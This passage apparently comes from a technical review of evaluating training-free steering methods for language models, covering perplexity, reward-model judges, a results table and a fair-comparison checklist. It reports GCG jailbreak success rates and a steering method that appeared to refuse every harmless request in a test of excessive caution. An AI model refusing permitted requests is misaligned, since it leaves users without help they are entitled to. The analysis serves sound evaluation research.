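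In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), Veličković, Barbero and colleagues study the related use of perplexity to measure how well a model predicts correct answers. They had models copy a string of zeros ending in a single 1. As the string got longer, the models became less likely to copy the 1. Perplexity still moved closer to its value for a string of zeros alone, because one wrong digit hardly affects an average over many easy ones.

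Their formula also shows how confidence can outweigh accuracy. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. Its perplexity is 1.65. Another model always has 99.9% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Its perplexity is 2.0, so the less accurate model gets the better (lower) score.

A target range for perplexity makes more sense than the lowest possible value, since both extremes can be bad. *Mirostat* (Varshney, 2020) found that very low perplexity went with excessive repetition and very high perplexity with incoherence, and tests with human raters supported the findings. *RangeSWA* (2026) interprets perplexity alongside the variety of words and the share of repeated four-word sequences. Those two added measures would expose the answer written four times, but neither can detect a fluent but false statement.

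### Judges, reward models and human readers

A model judge's scores can reflect meaning as well as probability, but its errors are a particular problem when the steering method relies on the same judge. Suppose a reward model scores 16 equally good texts, and the scores differ only by random error. On average, the highest score will be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. If the method selects that text and the same reward model evaluates it, the score will show a large improvement that does not exist. Scores from a second reward model, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first, would still show half of that improvement on average.

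The reward models used to train and test SIA were related, so GPT-4o's ratings are a useful check on SIA's scores. A judge can also miss damage because of its instructions, as when *CARE*'s classifier counted unreadable replies as safe.

Human readers can judge whether a change in a score is noticeable or important. For example, raters found DExperts no less fluent than GPT-2 despite its higher perplexity. But raters need clear instructions and suitable knowledge, which some annotators of African-American English lacked. The sample must also be large enough. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a 55 to 45 result could easily be chance.

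### Eleven settings on four models

In April 2026, Si and colleagues published a systematic comparison of methods that steer a model without training it. They surveyed 27 earlier papers and found that most focused on safety and few measured running costs. They then tested eight methods, in eleven settings, on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The tests covered safety, truthfulness, social bias, usefulness and resistance to attacks.

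The methods act on the prompt, the activations or the logits:

- SAGE uses the prompt to make the model judge whether a request is safe before it answers.
- CAA-H adds a fixed vector to the activations to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.
- SEA-T and SEA-B edit the activations to improve truthfulness and reduce social bias.
- DoLa-H contrasts logits from the model's final layer with logits from its earlier layers.
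- ROSE contrasts the model's logits with those it produces under a prompt that invites bad behaviour.

The study did not include a fixed list of biases. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, judged the replies to open-ended questions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The last column is the time per reply divided by the average number of tokens.

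| Method | Acts on | Harmful requests refused (%) | Judge's score (out of 10) | MMLU (%) | Seconds per reply | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 90.5 | 7.5 | 45.4 | 10.1 | 30 |
| Safety prompt | Prompt | 97.5 | 7.9 | 28.4 | 10.1 | 30 |
| SAGE | Prompt | 100 | 8.4 | 22.0 | 11.1 | 31 |
| CAA-H | Activations | 99.0 | 4.8 | 45.4 | 11.1 | 29 |
| SEA-T | Activations | 90.5 | 7.5 | 44.2 | 12.0 | 33 |
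| SEA-B | Activations | 7.0 | 1.0 | 46.5 | 15.5 | 31 |
| DoLa-H | Logits | 91.0 | 7.9 | 45.5 | 15.3 | 62 |
| ROSE | Logits | 83.0 | 7.8 | 28.5 | 20.4 | 59 |

Time per reply understates how much DoLa slows generation because its replies were 27% shorter. It took about 50% longer per reply but twice as long per token. Time per reply overstates the slowdown for SEA-B, which ran at normal speed per token. Its replies averaged exactly 500 tokens, which suggests that every reply ran to a length limit. ROSE ran at about half speed, but on Llama 2 7B it raised peak memory by only 4% because both of its runs use the same weights.

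The usefulness results depended heavily on the measure. On the 70-billion-parameter model, SEA-B raised MMLU from 63.8% to 72.2% but lowered the judge's score from 8.95 to 1.8. SAGE raised the judge's score to 9.7 but lowered MMLU to 23.3%. MMLU's multiple-choice questions need only short answers, which leave little room for the text to degrade. SAGE's low MMLU score may have come partly from the format, because its prompt tells the model to judge safety when the test requires it to answer the question.

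Si and colleagues conclude that methods that act on outputs generally have minimal impact on usefulness. That fits DoLa but not ROSE, which lost 17 percentage points on MMLU in the table and 15 on the 70-billion-parameter model. CAA-H left the MMLU score exactly unchanged on three of the four models, even where the judge's score fell sharply, so its vector may not have been active during the MMLU test.

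ROSE cut the success rate of GCG attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model from 58% to 14%, and SAGE cut it to zero. But accuracy on a test of social bias fell from 83.7% to 68.6% with ROSE and to 52.1% with SAGE. Si and colleagues also tried eight combinations of methods on Llama 2 7B, and none improved all three of safety, truthfulness and social bias.

The safety scores are also flawed because the software detected refusals by searching for set phrases. An unreadable reply contains none of them, so it counts as a failure to refuse, which may explain much of SEA-B's 7%. The phrases also include single words such as "harmful" and "illegal". On Mistral 7B, SAGE appeared to refuse every harmless request in a test of excessive caution, yet the judge gave its ordinary replies 9.05 out of 10. Some of the apparent refusals may have called the request "not harmful" and then answered it.

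### What a fair comparison needs

Settings unrelated to the intervention can change a score more than the intervention does. In tests by Luv Verma, Qwen3-8B solved 0.08% of GSM8K problems with a limit of eight tokens per reply, 51.6% with 256 and 93.2% with 1,024. Scores for one set of replies ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%, depending on which of three programs extracted the final answer. Verma also cites a study in which changing only the engine moved a model's GSM8K accuracy by up to 16.6 points.

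A fair comparison therefore keeps the model, the questions, the length limit, the answer extraction, the engine and the hardware the same. It also needs these measurements:

- latency for a single request and throughput at several batch sizes, with speculative decoding wherever the method allows it
- average reply length and the share of replies that reach the limit
- peak memory, and the cost of any training or sampling done in advance
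- accuracy on tasks with known answers, along with perplexity and repetition
- ratings from a judge that played no part in the steering, checked against human readers on a sample
- results at several strengths, on questions that nobody used to choose the strength

A method should also be compared with alternatives given the same amount of computation. A contrastive method that needs two forward passes per token should at least beat generating two ordinary replies and choosing the better one. It should also beat greedy decoding and the plausibility constraint alone, which each need only one pass per token.
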